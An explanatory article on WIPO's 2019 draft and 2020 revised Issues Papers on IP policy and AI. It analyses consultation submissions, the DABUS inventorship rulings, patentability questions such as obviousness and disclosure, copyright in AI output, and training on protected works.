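# WIPO's Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence (2019–2020)

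## How the paper was drafted, opened to comment and revised

In December 2019 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) published its *Draft Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (the draft paper), a list of the questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises for intellectual property (IP). IP law gives people rights over inventions, creative works, brands and the like. WIPO asked anyone interested whether these were the right questions. It received more than 250 replies and published a longer list in May 2020, the *Revised issues paper on intellectual property policy and artificial intelligence* (the revised paper). About three years before chatbots reached the general public, the two papers recorded what IP officials, companies and scholars thought was unsettled, but they set no rules.

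WIPO is a specialized agency of the United Nations. States founded it by a convention signed on 14 July 1967. WIPO (2024) described its work as helping creators protect their IP across borders and providing a forum for new problems. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, wrote both papers. The Secretariat does not make law or speak for the member states, so neither paper binds a court, a legislature or a patent office.

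IP law includes several separate rights. A patent gives its owner control over a new, useful and non-obvious invention for a limited time. Copyright protects the way original literary and artistic works express ideas, but not the ideas themselves. Design rights cover the look of a product. A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that buyers use to recognize where goods or services come from. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information for as long as its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

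### The call for comments

By 2019 WIPO had three lines of work on AI. The first concerned the tools that IP offices use, such as software for translating documents or finding similar logos. The second was a collection of governments' AI strategies and laws, which WIPO calls a clearing house. The third was policy. On 27 September 2019 WIPO held an open meeting on policy, the first session of the WIPO Conversation on IP and AI. Member states, companies, researchers and non-governmental organizations attended. The aim, according to WIPO's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy*, was to work out together "the questions that policymakers need to ask". Participants agreed in outline to continue in a more structured way, and the Secretariat's first job was to draft the list of questions.

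WIPO published the draft paper on 13 December 2019 and invited public comments until 14 February 2020. It asked whether it had identified the issues correctly and whether any were missing. It said that answers to the paper's questions "are not required at this stage".

Some respondents followed WIPO's instructions and suggested questions rather than answering them. Isilda Costa, writing from Portugal as an individual, suggested only two, both about the use of AI in IP offices. Australia's government proposed extra questions on inventorship, such as whether legislators should settle the matter or leave it to judges. Many other respondents answered the questions. IPWatchdog, a news site on patent law and policy, quoted Intel's reply that "an inventor must be a human being" and a similar one from Philips, while the institute that represents British patent attorneys said it had no single view.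 Such answers are good evidence of what a particular company wanted in early 2020, but they are a poor measure of the balance of opinion, because WIPO had not asked for them and the respondents who followed its instructions most closely gave none.

### Who replied

Director General Francis Gurry reported on 20 February, in WIPO's *More than 250 Submissions Received on AI and IP Policy Public Consultation* (2020), that respondents had called the questions a thorough foundation for discussion. IPWatchdog counted 22 member states, more than 100 organizations and more than 100 individuals among the respondents.

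The fullest record is WIPO's online database of submissions, which has 264 entries. Of these, 35 come from 23 member states, 3 from intergovernmental bodies, 46 from non-governmental organizations, 60 from "corporations" and 120 from "individuals". There were fewer respondents than entries because translations are listed separately. Morocco, for example, has four entries, and the Chinese search company Baidu has two. The labels can also mislead, since WIPO filed the American Bar Association and the Wikimedia Foundation under corporations, and the universities under individuals.

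Another WIPO web page, *Submissions Received on the Draft Issues Paper on IP Policy and AI*, links to documents from 44 states, nearly twice as many as the database, but none from the United States. WIPO appears to have put the wrong documents under that heading. The file for Bulgaria is a copy of WIPO's *Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2020), a separate form with 16 questions about each country's existing AI strategy, legislation and case law. Bulgaria and 26 of the other 43 states have no entry in the database of comments. The best estimate is therefore that 22 or 23 governments commented on the draft paper.

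Comments from two important patent offices seem to be missing. IPWatchdog reported that the American reply came from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, and that WIPO had published nothing from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The database now has two American entries and does not name the office behind either, so the patent office may have contributed later. The European Patent Office has no entry, although the institute of professionals who represent clients before it does. Both offices had a current interest in the subject. While the comment period was still open, the European office issued a decision on two applications that named an AI system as inventor, and the American office decided a similar case in April.

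Respondents chose whether to comment and which issues to address. The database lists the issue numbers that each entry covers. About 148 entries address authorship and about 138 address inventorship, compared with just over 60 on deepfakes, which are AI-generated likenesses of real people. These counts reflect where organized interests were paying attention in early 2020, which may not be where the hardest problems lay.

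Some interests sent comments through several organizations. There is nothing improper in this, but a tally of the submissions would count those interests more than once. The record industry replied through its international federation and through national bodies in Britain, Germany, Italy, India and the United States. AIPPI, the international association of IP lawyers, sent comments, and so did its British and Latvian groups.

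Some replies even share their text. Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2020), in *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, a nine-page reply from a research institute in Munich, complained that the Secretariat had used several terms for AI's part in inventing "without explaining or properly delineating between these notions". They proposed three categories:

- AI-generated inventions, where AI acts without human intervention;
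- AI-assisted inventions, where people use AI as a tool to invent;
- AI-implemented inventions, where AI is a component of the thing invented.

Germany's government returned a marked-up copy of WIPO's draft. One marginal comment makes the institute's complaint in the same words and then lists the same three categories. Another makes the institute's request for "a more detailed characterization of problems". The institute dated its comments 11 February. It seems more likely that a ministry borrowed from the institute than the reverse, but either way the matching comments are not independent readings of the draft.

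In its reply, as quoted by IPWatchdog, the European Union wanted the list to cover how IP offices could identify AI-generated or AI-assisted inventions. Germany, an EU member, had also said this question was missing.

### How the Secretariat revised the list

The revised paper is dated 21 May 2020, and WIPO (2020) announced it on 29 May. The paper's introduction explains how the Secretariat revised the draft. The Secretariat added sections where the replies had exposed a clear gap. It kept to substantive legal questions and took up only a limited number of the follow-on questions that respondents had proposed. It left out ethics, technical standards and privacy, which many respondents had raised, because WIPO's mandate covers only IP. On those subjects, the paper refers to WIPO's contacts with other UN bodies, including UNESCO, which had begun work on a global instrument on the ethics of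 AI. Where respondents contradicted one another, the Secretariat changed nothing, in order to "maintain a neutral position".

That last rule makes the revised paper hard to use as evidence. A question may be unchanged because nobody objected to it or because respondents disagreed about it, and the Secretariat did not mark which. Leaving the text alone is also probably not neutral, since it keeps the Secretariat's own first framing. For example, Drexl and colleagues had objected to the phrase "AI-generated works" because "works" is copyright's term for the things it protects, so using it assumes part of the answer. They suggested "AI-generated output" instead. In the revised paper, the Secretariat defined "output" as a general word for inventions, works, designs and trademarks, but it kept "AI-generated works" in the copyright questions.

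The Secretariat did not apply the rules rigidly. It softened one of the most contested statements in the draft paper, that AI can generate inventions autonomously. Ethics returned in a question on whether a social or ethical interest should override trade secrets, and privacy laws appear in the first question on data. Germany had asked for a separate heading on unfair competition law, which deals with dishonest commercial conduct. The Secretariat declined and instead spread questions on the subject across other sections.

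The list roughly doubled in length:

| Section | Draft paper: issues | Draft paper: questions | Revised paper: issues | Revised paper: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | none | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Patents | 1–5 | 17 | 2–6 | 25 |
| Copyright and related rights | 6–9 | 11 | 7–10 | 24 |
| Data | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Designs | 11 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Trademarks | none | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Trade secrets | none | 0 | 14 | 7 |
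| Technology gap and capacity building | 12 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Decisions by IP offices | 13 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| **Total** | **13 issues** | **41** | **16 issues** | **85** |

The figure of 85 comes from the Chinese text, WIPO's *经修订的关于知识产权政策和人工智能问题的议题文件* (2020). WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the lightly updated English version that WIPO published in 2026 (the 2026 reissue), has the same number. These are counts of numbered or lettered items, and an item can contain several questions. One item, on concealing AI's part in an invention, has five question marks.

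The three new sections, on definitions, trademarks and trade secrets, account for only 16 of the 44 additional questions. The copyright section grew most, by 13 questions. IPWatchdog's *WIPO Revises and Expands AI Policy Issues* (2020) called the changes to that section "not substantial", and part of the growth did come from the Secretariat splitting single items into two or more. But splitting does not easily explain the increase in authorship questions from three to eight.

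A few of the additions can be traced to a source. Drexl and colleagues had written that the functions, law and practice of trademarks might need rethinking, given the growing use of AI in marketing and the "proliferation of AI used by consumers". The Secretariat rephrased that sentence as a question, with few other changes.

Drexl and colleagues also commented on disclosure, the rule that a patent applicant must explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. They thought the rule raised no obvious difficulty for inventions that people make with AI's help, because the applicant has to explain the result, not the tools used to reach it. They argued that problems arose when AI was part of the invention itself, so they proposed asking how the current rules apply to "inventions claiming AI" and whether those rules serve their purpose. The Secretariat adopted the question almost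 word for word, but asked it about "AI-generated and AI-assisted inventions", even though Drexl and colleagues had set AI-assisted inventions aside.

Small respondents may also have had some effect. Costa had suggested asking whether offices should allow automated decisions when they grant rights, and the revised paper includes a very similar question, though someone else may have proposed it too.

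### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

The Secretariat wrote the glossary because many respondents had asked what the paper's terms meant. As worded in the 2026 reissue, it defines AI as "a discipline of computer science" that aims to develop machines that can carry out tasks thought to require human intelligence, with limited or no human intervention. The paper generally equates AI with "narrow AI", meaning techniques programmed to perform individual tasks.

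Two further definitions matter more because many of the other questions depend on them. An output is AI-generated, or "generated autonomously by AI", when AI produces it without human intervention; the Secretariat added that such AI can change its behavior in response to unanticipated information or events. An output is AI-assisted when AI produces it with "material human intervention and/or direction". The glossary does not include the institute's third category, AI-implemented inventions.

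The two definitions leave a gap. Suppose someone types a one-line request and a program returns a picture. Read literally, the definitions don't make the picture AI-generated, because a person intervened. It is AI-assisted only if one line of text counts as material intervention or direction; otherwise it is neither. The Secretariat knew the boundary was unsettled and began the revised list of questions by asking whether the law should define it and "How much human input should be considered material?" The other two glossary questions are about which further terms need defining and whether they can be defined without tying them to current technology.

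Many of the patent and copyright questions concern only AI-generated outputs, so their scope depends on how much human input counts as material. If a short instruction is enough to make an output AI-assisted, these questions apply to very little, since somebody nearly always gives an instruction, but if the threshold is high, they apply to a large share of what people now make with AI.

WIPO had planned the second session of the Conversation for Geneva on 11 and 12 May 2020, but moved it online to 7–9 July, with two hours of discussion a day. A third session followed in November. According to CIPIT's *WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report from a research center at Strathmore University in Kenya, many participants could not tell what would amount to material intervention or how anyone would assess it, given how much human input varies.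 Some also noticed that the glossary's broad definition of AI seemed to describe general AI, while the Secretariat had narrow uses in mind. At the third session Simone, in an intervention published by Macquarie University in Australia, warned that without a clear sense of the two terms the international conversation could proceed "at cross purposes".

### The 2026 reissue

WIPO left the threshold open when it republished the revised paper, lightly updated, in 2026. The Secretariat reworded some of the introduction, for example to record that the clearing house now exists, and replaced the paragraph numbers with headings, but kept the same 85 questions. In an editor's note, WIPO acknowledged that the text mainly reflects the position in 2020 and sent readers to its website for current work, including *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Resources and Capacity Building* and a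 Global Forum on IP and AI scheduled for 9 and 10 November 2026.

In the same note, WIPO calls its own analysis "a remarkably accurate assessment" of the questions that still shape the debate, but offers no evidence for this. Since the Secretariat mostly asked questions and made few predictions, "accurate" can mean little more than that people are still debating the same questions. The glossary does define AI, but its definition is dated. The 2026 reissue still equates AI with programs built for individual tasks, which poorly describes a language model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions.

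## Patents for inventions made with AI

Both papers base their patent questions on a claim about what AI can do. In the draft paper, the Secretariat wrote that "it would now seem clear that inventions can be autonomously generated by AI". Its only evidence was several reported patent applications that named an AI program as the inventor. Such applications show what the applicants believed or wanted to test, but not what the software did.

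Drexl and colleagues asked the Secretariat to clarify the claim and support it. They noted that a WIPO background document of May 2019 had called the idea of AI solving problems autonomously "a science fiction". Germany repeated the request in the comments that WIPO published. According to IPWatchdog, IBM UK and Siemens also wanted clearer wording.

The Secretariat kept the phrase "it would now seem clear" in the revised paper and applied it only to the claim that AI's role in inventing "is increasing", which hardly anyone would dispute. But the questions on inventorship still concern only AI-generated inventions, so anyone answering them has to assume that AI can generate inventions, a claim the Secretariat had stopped making.

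The Secretariat has since been more cautious about whether AI can invent autonomously. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a compilation of national laws and rulings, states that AI is generally believed to be unable to do so as yet. But that passage dates from 2023, and the Secretariat has since updated only other parts of the document, so it is poor evidence about the AI systems of 2026.

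### The DABUS applications

The Secretariat had in mind applications from Stephen Thaler, who developed and owns an AI system called DABUS. In 2018 Thaler applied for patents in Britain and at the European Patent Office (EPO), and later named DABUS as the inventor. One application was for a food or drink container with a fractal surface, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together. The other was for an emergency light that flashes at about four hertz in a pattern designed to attract attention. The applications eventually reached 18 jurisdictions, according to the *Patent* page of The Artificial Inventor Project, the website of Thaler's legal team.

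In its simplest form, DABUS consists of two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many internal connections. The first network learns from a set of data, then alters its own connections at random, which corrupts what it has learned and produces variations on it. The second network has information about what the first one learned, so it can assess how new each variation is, and it can turn the level of disruption up or down. Thaler's side maintains that nobody told DABUS to invent a flashing light, only to look for things that could prevent death. WIPO took this account from Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey and a member of the legal team, and qualified it with words such as "allegedly".

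The revised paper cites three refusals of these applications. The British office refused on 4 December 2019, nine days before WIPO published the draft paper. The EPO followed in January 2020 and the American office in April. The American office relied on statutory words such as "individual" and "whoever". The EPO reasoned that an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot hold or transfer rights. The British office added that even if DABUS were an inventor, no law would transfer its invention to Thaler. None of these grounds required the offices to determine whether DABUS had invented anything by itself. The British hearing officer, as quoted by the National Law Review, conceded that the present system "does not cater for such inventions" and called for a wider debate.

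### Who can be the inventor

Inventorship matters even though companies own most patents, because the right to a patent normally starts with the inventor and passes to an employer or buyer by law or contract. If an invention has no inventor in the legal sense, the company has nobody to get the right from.

The draft paper had three questions: whether the law should permit or require an applicant to name an AI as inventor, or require the applicant to name a human; who should own the patent; and whether the law should exclude AI-generated inventions from patents altogether. Switzerland, in its edits to the draft published by WIPO, said that the question about exclusion should come first, because excluding these inventions would make the other questions unnecessary. It also pointed out that the next section of the draft contained nearly the same question.

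The revised paper has eight questions. The Secretariat moved the one about exclusion to the next section and began instead with whether AI-generated inventions need patents or a similar incentive at all. It split the question about naming into two and kept the one about ownership. The other four, all new, cover whether an AI could be sole inventor or only a joint one, what protection would remain without patents, whether applicants would hide AI's role, and how infringement and liability would be affected. The revised paper no longer includes the option of *requiring* applicants to name an AI.

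Respondents who wanted inventors to be human gave different reasons in the replies quoted by IPWatchdog. Intel wanted the law to rule out AI inventors. Philips thought the usual criteria were enough and wrote that "whoever contributed to providing a solution to a problem, is an inventor". On that view AI changes little, because some person has nearly always contributed. Ericsson thought the concept of an inventor might need revising once artificial general intelligence (AI that can work across many fields) existed. It had no firm opinion on whether to amend patent law or create a new right.

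Knowledge Ecology International (2020), a non-profit group that campaigns on access to knowledge, took a harder line, opposing any patents for inventions by AI. It also wanted audits in which people claiming an invention would have to show that a human had made it. The group feared that AI could "create a deluge of protected inventions" and block creative work by humans. Germany asked how patent offices would cope with the extra applications.

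The UK's Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys (CIPA) reported that its members disagreed about whether an AI could be an inventor. Many would accept one if a human who made the same contribution would qualify, while others wanted at least one human inventor. CIPA also said that the existing tests for inventorship may work badly when the main contributor is a machine, because courts developed them to decide which people in a group had contributed enough. A company that names a human who did too little could later lose its patent. Australia's government took no side and proposed further questions, including whether countries needed consistent rules and how to resolve disputes if an AI were the inventor.

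*Intervention for the Second Session of the WIPO Conversation* (Abbott, 2020), given later at the July meeting rather than in reply to the call for comments, made the fullest case for naming AI as an inventor. Abbott calls an invention "AI-generated" if no person applied inventive skill to it, even if people set the problem and ran the program. This definition is much wider than the revised paper's, which covers only inventions made without any human intervention. Abbott reported that Siemens had been unable to file for patents on some AI output because it could not identify anyone who met the criteria for an inventor.

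Abbott's main argument was that patents motivate the people who build, own and use AI, though not the machines themselves, so refusing patents would discourage companies from using AI even where it invents better than people do. His other main argument was that if the law requires a human to be named as inventor, people will claim credit for work they have not done, and someone who merely asked a question will be treated as equal to a real inventor. He wanted the patent to belong to the AI's owner, not to the AI.

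These are good arguments, but neither requires the law to call the AI an inventor. The argument about incentives supports allowing patents on AI-generated inventions, which a legislature could do by treating the AI's owner or user as the inventor. The argument about honesty supports telling the public what the AI did, and a separate statement on the application form could do that.

Another solution would be to let a company be the inventor. The EU and its member states suggested discussing this in their joint reply, which is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Switzerland drafted a question on whether the law should permit or require applicants to name the company that developed, owned or used the AI. Switzerland also asked whether to abolish the duty to name a human. Neither idea is in the revised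 list, and the Secretariat did not explain why. The omission is a pity because a company can hold and transfer rights, so naming one would avoid the objection that defeated DABUS. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they already allow a company to be named as the inventor.

### What counts as obvious

An invention also has to be non-obvious to a person skilled in the art, the imagined ordinary specialist in its field. With AI, whether an invention passes this test can depend on which tools that specialist has. Suppose an AI system screens ten million molecules in an afternoon and finds one that blocks a particular enzyme. A chemist working without AI would have had no reason to try that molecule.

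If the test is based on that unaided chemist, the compound is not obvious and the company can have its patent. If it is based on a chemist with the screening software that everyone in the field uses, the compound may well be obvious, because running the search is routine. CIPA pointed out that even when it is obvious to use AI on a problem, the answer may depend on how someone configured the system and what data they trained it on, so a company with an unusual training set might still get a patent.

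If the test replaces the chemist with an AI, it is hard to know what "obvious" means. The British group of AIPPI, in comments published by WIPO, asked how anyone would measure it. Abbott suggested looking at economic signs, such as a long-unmet need, or checking whether an AI could reproduce the invention. In this example, someone would repeat the search, and if the same molecule came up, the company would get no patent.

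Switzerland asked whether such a test should use the most powerful AI available or an average one that smaller firms could also afford. If the test used the most powerful system, the compound would be obvious even if only two companies in the world could have found it that way, and a small laboratory that reached it through years of experiments would get no patent. If the test used an average system, the owner of the most powerful one could patent whatever it found easily and others missed, so patents would partly reward computing power. The average system fits existing law better, since the skilled person is by definition ordinary. *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* describes a similar position taken by AIPPI, in which the skilled person is human and uses AI only where that is "expected from the average person in the field".

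CIPA, Knowledge Ecology International and AIPPI's British group have little in common, but all three proposed defining the skilled person as a human specialist with AI tools. The Secretariat did not add this option to its revised question, which still offers a choice between keeping the skilled person and replacing that person with an AI. It did add a question on whether to retain the non-obviousness requirement at all, describing the requirement as "fundamentally associated with human acts of invention". That description is doubtful. When a British judge used similar reasoning against DABUS, the Court of Appeal disagreed, pointing out that the test concerns how an imagined skilled person would behave, not how the actual inventor thought.

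Both papers also ask whether AI output should count as prior art, the public knowledge against which examiners compare an invention. CIPA and Knowledge Ecology International both said yes. CIPA attached the usual conditions that the material be public, that its content and date be reliable, and that it give a specialist enough detail to carry out the invention. A bare list of ten million molecules would probably not meet the last condition for most of them. Igbokwe (2024), in *Human to machine innovation*, warned that if AI inventions cannot have a legal inventor, they will automatically become prior art and make "myriads" of later inventions obvious. "Automatically" is too strong, because an invention becomes prior art only when it becomes public, and a company that cannot get a patent has a reason to keep its invention secret.

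### Disclosure and concealment

The disclosure rule is fairly easy to meet for the compound, because the applicant explains how to make the molecule and a chemist can follow the instructions without the AI that found it. CIPA mentioned one difficulty. Under British and European law, the application must make it at least plausible that the compound treats the condition. An applicant could rely on an AI prediction, which is cheaper than an experiment, but examiners may not believe it.

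An invention that is itself a learning system is much harder to describe in a patent application. What the system does depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and these depend on the training data. Two teams can train the same published algorithm on different data and end up with systems that behave differently. If the system keeps learning, it will also come to differ from the version in the application. Asked whether describing the initial algorithm was enough, Knowledge Ecology International answered, "Obviously not." CIPA thought an applicant could describe either the trained system, or the untrained one together with the training method and the type of data.

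The draft paper also raised the idea of letting applicants deposit an algorithm. Patent law already lets them deposit a sample of a microorganism, because a written description may not be enough to reproduce a living strain. In the revised paper, the Secretariat extended the idea to training data. CIPA would accept a voluntary scheme. Switzerland asked whether authorities and competitors should have the right to run the deposited algorithm in a test environment to see what it discloses. Such a right seems essential, since a reader can learn almost nothing from a file of several million numbers without running it.

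Some people hoped that disclosure could also reveal which inventions AI had made. Drexl and colleagues doubted that it was suitable for this. They wrote that the patent system has never required applicants to say how an invention came about, partly because such a rule might be impossible to enforce. An application for a compound looks the same whether it came from a chemist or a program.

That is also why concealment is easy. The revised paper asks whether applicants will hide the AI's involvement if AI-generated inventions cannot have patents, and how anyone could detect it. It suggests two remedies, a log of what each participant did and a declaration of any AI involvement. A declaration is easy to make but depends on honesty. A log would be better evidence, though the applicant would keep it. The worry is reasonable. Abbott wrote that people have claimed since the 1980s to hold patents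 on AI-generated inventions, and that lawyers advised some of the earliest applicants to list themselves as the inventors.

### The law in late 2026

Courts and patent offices have since given a fairly uniform answer on whether an AI can be an inventor. These are the main DABUS decisions in WIPO's compilation of August 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Latest main decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit, 2022 | Inventors must be human; the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 |
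| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | Inventors must be human; owning the AI gives no right to a patent |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal, February 2026 | Refused Thaler's later attempts to name himself while crediting DABUS |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | Inventors must be human, but a substantial human influence on the result is enough |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 2025 | DABUS cannot be the inventor; Thaler can |
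| Japan | Supreme Court, March 2026 | Dismissed the appeal, so inventors must be human |
| China | Patent office review panel, January 2024 | Inventors must be human; the applicant went to court |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 2024 | Inventors must be human |
| India | Patent office, April 2026 | DABUS cannot be the inventor; the invention also lacks an inventive step |
| Australia | Full Federal Court, April 2022 | Reversed a 2021 ruling that an AI could be an inventor |
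| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Granted a patent naming DABUS, without examining the invention |

The Artificial Inventor Project lists Germany, Switzerland and South Africa as jurisdictions that have granted the applications, which overstates the outcomes in Germany and Switzerland. The German grant is a utility model, a registered right separate from a patent, and the Swiss court only ordered the patent office to continue its examination.

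The courts agree that a patent application must name a human inventor, but they differ on how much that person must have done. For the Swiss court, it was enough that Thaler had trained and used DABUS, recognized its output as a patentable invention and applied for the patent. Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he "caused" DABUS to generate the invention. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed that the inventor must be human and that a substantial influence on the result was enough. Daria Kim, one of the Max Planck researchers who had commented on the draft paper, criticized the German courts for not examining whether the named person had truly invented anything.

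The EPO accepted in 2021 that European law does not limit patents to inventions conceived by humans, so the only problem was whom to name as inventor. Thaler filed a new application that named himself but stated that DABUS had conceived the invention, and the EPO refused it because the statement contradicted his claim to be the inventor. In February 2026 the appeal board also rejected the "caused" wording, which was much the same as the German version. It declined to consider a version that simply named Thaler, because he had submitted it too late. In Britain, Thaler tried naming himself after he lost in the Supreme Court, and the patent office replied that there was clear evidence he had never believed he was the inventor.

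In both places, Thaler's openness about DABUS counted against him. The British office does not normally investigate who invented something, so he would probably have passed this stage if he had named himself from the start and not mentioned the AI. The concern about concealment in the revised paper was therefore justified, at least in that applicants have an incentive to hide an AI's role.

American practice now follows the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). It replaced guidance from February 2024 that had applied the test for joint inventors to people working with AI. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Whether or not AI was used, the inventor must have formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough.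 The office will also not let an American application claim the earlier filing date of a foreign one that names an AI as sole inventor, so applicants cannot use the South African patent's filing date.

It is unclear how this standard applies to the compound. The chemist set the goal of finding a molecule that blocks the enzyme, and the program produced the specific molecule. Perhaps the chemist conceived the invention when they read and understood the result, but the guidance does not settle this. It states that AI may "generate ideas" and remains a tool of the human who conceived the invention, which assumes that a human conceived it. It does not ask applicants to declare or log their use of AI, and examiners generally presume that the named inventors are correct. The issue will probably reach a court only when a competitor challenges such a patent, the risk CIPA described in 2020.

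## Copyright in AI output, training on protected works, and deepfakes

In most countries, copyright begins when someone creates an original work, without an application naming the author. Whether AI output has an owner therefore often becomes an issue only after someone else has copied it.

The WIPO Secretariat's draft paper presented the question of copyright in AI-generated works as a choice between two values. Denying copyright would favor "the dignity of human creativity over machine creativity", while granting it would favor giving consumers as many creative works as possible and place equal value on human and machine creativity.

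The Secretariat kept this passage in the revised paper, but it describes the choice badly because it assumes that more copyright means more works. That is plausible for a novelist who has to live on the income from a book, but much less so for a program that can make another thousand pictures at almost no cost. Consumers can also enjoy pictures that nobody owns, usually for free. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) complained that the Secretariat's questions seemed to rely on "a suite of unspoken assumptions", and the link between copyright and supply may well be one of them.

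### Who, if anyone, owns AI output

The Secretariat listed several options in the draft paper. The law could require a human creator, so nobody would own output made without one. It could allow copyright in AI-generated works and give it to some person or company. It could make the AI a legal person, which people could govern and sell like a corporation. Or it could create a special-purpose (*sui generis*) right, perhaps with a shorter term than copyright.

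Several respondents dismissed the idea of legal personality for AI. Knowledge Ecology International's entire answer was "Whoa." The Wikimedia Foundation (2020), which runs Wikipedia, thought that if machines ever became persons, their liberty and freedom from involuntary servitude should come before their copyrights. Drexl and colleagues wanted legislators to consider the question for the legal system as a whole. The revised paper keeps the option and adds a question about how it would fit with moral rights, such as an author's right to be named.

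Knowledge Ecology International wanted only humans to have copyright. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, agreed. It argued that an AI needs no reward to produce works, and that the people who write the software already have copyright in it. It also feared litigation if copyright covered every picture made by a program that produces them in bulk.

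In the marked-up draft that WIPO published, Germany considered the two justifications for copyright. One is the author's personal right in the work, which matters little here because an AI has no personality. The other is market failure, because people would not create some works without an exclusive right. Germany observed that AI had "developed rapidly even without a protection system", so it might not need one.

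This is fairly weak evidence, because how fast companies improved their programs has little bearing on whether anyone would publish what the programs produced. Germany also proposed a better question, whether there were areas where people did not use AI because its output had no protection. The amount of AI text and pictures that people have published since 2022, often without being sure they owned any of it, suggests that there were few such areas.

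The case for protection is mostly about investment. A company may spend heavily on generating and sorting thousands of melodies, and a rival could copy the best ones for nothing. Abbott argued that patents motivate the people who build, own and use AI, and the same reasoning applies here. CCIA's point about software copyright does not fully answer this argument, because the company that generates the melodies may not have written the program. But CCIA accepted that people should own the original expression they add to AI output, so the company could protect its changes to the melodies, though not the raw output.

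Knowledge Ecology International's speaker at the July meeting warned that rights created to protect investment "do not always end well" (*KEI at WIPO conversation on intellectual property (IP) and artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2020). He cited the EU's special rights for databases and broadcasters, noting that the United States has no equivalent yet leads in database services and streaming. That comparison proves little, because the American lead has many other possible causes. He argued more convincingly that legislators often leave exceptions out of special rights, and that a copyright term designed around human authors makes no sense for a machine.

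Switzerland thought it too early to decide on a special right for AI-generated works. In its edits, published by WIPO, it asked for evidence on whether legislation was necessary and how much protection would be appropriate. In the revised paper, the Secretariat added a question about whether these works should fall into the public domain or have a special right, given that AI can make "a plethora of works in a very short time with decreasing investment". If investment is decreasing, there is less need for a right to protect it.

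Most real cases involve a person as well as a program, and Drexl and colleagues considered it "even more urgent" to settle how much human guidance copyright requires. Switzerland listed the acts that might count:

- creating or running the AI;
- choosing the training data or the input;
- adjusting the network's parameters or its selection algorithm;
- selecting the output.

The Wikimedia Foundation thought existing law could settle the authorship of AI output, using the example of a 3D printer. A sculptor who designs a figure and prints it is the author, even if the printer runs too long and produces something unexpected. If the sculptor only switches the printer on and it extrudes a blob of plastic, the result has no author. If the sculptor presses a button to print a model horse that came with the machine, the manufacturer may own its copyright.

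The Foundation opposed giving developers the copyright in everything people make with their software, because the makers of a word processor that rephrases sentences could then claim rights in every text written on it. Two users who made similar creative choices with the same tool could each own their result, but neither could stop the other from using theirs.

Three of the Secretariat's new questions match points that Drexl and colleagues had raised: whether AI output can be original, how to identify the creator of an AI-assisted work, and whether protection should extend to related rights, which cover performances, recordings and broadcasts. The Secretariat also dropped its claim that AI could produce works "autonomously". Unfortunately, it did not include the Swiss list in the revised paper, which would have made the question about human input much easier to answer.

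A US appeals court has since addressed this question, ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler was again the applicant, this time for a picture that he credited entirely to an AI system. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, covers the more common case of people who use AI as a tool. It concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the result. Users can still hold copyright in their own expression where it remains visible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of the output.

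The Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view in November 2023, accepting a man as the author of an AI-generated picture because he had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. Britain's copyright act of 1988 had gone further. It protected works with no human author for 50 years and gave ownership to whoever had arranged for their creation. So most of the options in the draft paper, though not legal personality for the AI, already had some basis in law somewhere.

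### Training on protected works

Suppose a company copies 100,000 recorded songs without permission to train a program that composes music. The draft paper contained six questions about such a case, which form a rough decision tree. The first was whether the training should count as copyright infringement. If not, the Secretariat asked whether the law should include an explicit exception for it.

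The Issues Paper listed further questions that would arise if training AI on copyrighted works without permission counted as infringement. How would such a rule affect the development of AI? Should the law excuse limited uses, such as research? How would the rule fit with existing exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works to analyze them by computer? Should governments make it easier for AI companies to get licenses? How would copyright owners find out that their works had been used?

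A broad exception to infringement would leave the company in much the same position as a finding of no infringement, except that legislators can attach conditions to an exception. Germany pointed out that the EU had provisionally answered these questions in a 2019 directive. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access do so for any purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. Under Article 4, the company could therefore use a song it had accessed lawfully, unless the record label had opted out.

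Respondents on both sides disliked the wording. In its *Recording Industry Association of America Response to Comment Request* (2020), the trade body for the major American record companies objected that "learning" and "training" obscured the fact that companies were copying works. Some people had compared training to reading a book, and the trade body replied that the reader had bought the book first. Sixteen members of the Global Expert Network on Copyright User Rights, a group of copyright scholars, also wanted the Secretariat to name the acts involved, such as "the making and storing of reproductions". The Secretariat nevertheless kept its phrase "the use of the data subsisting in copyright works" and defined it in the glossary.

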